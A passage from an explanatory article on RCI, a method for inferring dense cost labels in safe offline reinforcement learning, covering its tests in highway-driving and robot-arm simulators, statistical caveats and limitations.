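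Gelo and colleagues also write that CPQ could replace the learning algorithm they use "without modification". However, CPQ's filter would have trouble with these costs, because part of the cost of a violation is assigned to earlier steps. In the example, once the prediction has reached 0.85, driving on into the truck adds only 0.15. With an exact cost critic and a limit of 0.2, that action would pass the filter, although its cost under the original labels would be 1. Braking would have a negative cost, since it lowers the prediction. The costs still rank the two actions correctly, so they can be used by a method that compares actions, but not by one that tests each action against a fixed limit.

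### Tests on a highway and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI in two simulators, with 5,000 logged episodes in each. In one, a car drives on a busy highway and commits a violation if it comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the other, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for targets near a spherical hazard zone. The data came from policies that had learned the task while ignoring safety, though the main highway dataset was an equal mix of data from these policies and random driving.

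All versions used the same BCQ-Lag learner and differed only in their costs. Besides RCI, one version ignored cost, one used the original sparse labels, and one used a classifier that estimates whether a step belongs to an unsafe run and whether the violation occurs at that step. RCI led to fewer violations than the sparse labels and the classifier in both simulators, and Gelo and colleagues report an overall reduction of roughly fivefold.

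They found no significant loss of return on the highway compared with the version that ignores cost (p = 0.35). With five training runs per version, a difference must exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate loss. Selection also makes the violation rates look better, as it did CORSDICE's results. For each method, including the baselines, they tried five budgets with three policies each and reported the policy with the fewest violations.

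Maps of the learned critics support the explanation that denser costs help. Predicted cost rose gradually with RCI as the car approached traffic, whereas with sparse labels it stayed close to zero except at the point of violation, even when the car was dangerously close to another vehicle.

Wrong labels also increased violations less with RCI than with the sparse labels or the classifier. Gelo and colleagues tested this by moving the stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction and, separately, by reversing the labels of 20% of the runs. A model that learns from thousands of runs can average out some wrong labels, whereas a critic trained on the raw labels treats each one as a cost that occurred.

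The inferred costs reflect correlation, not causation. If the logged cars usually changed lanes shortly before a violation, the model may assign the cost to the lane change even when the real cause was speed. RCI also needs enough safe runs to learn what safe behaviour looks like, and Gelo and colleagues expect a log dominated by unsafe runs to make the policy overcautious. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, a log with few violations, by using a learned model to generate the missing costs.
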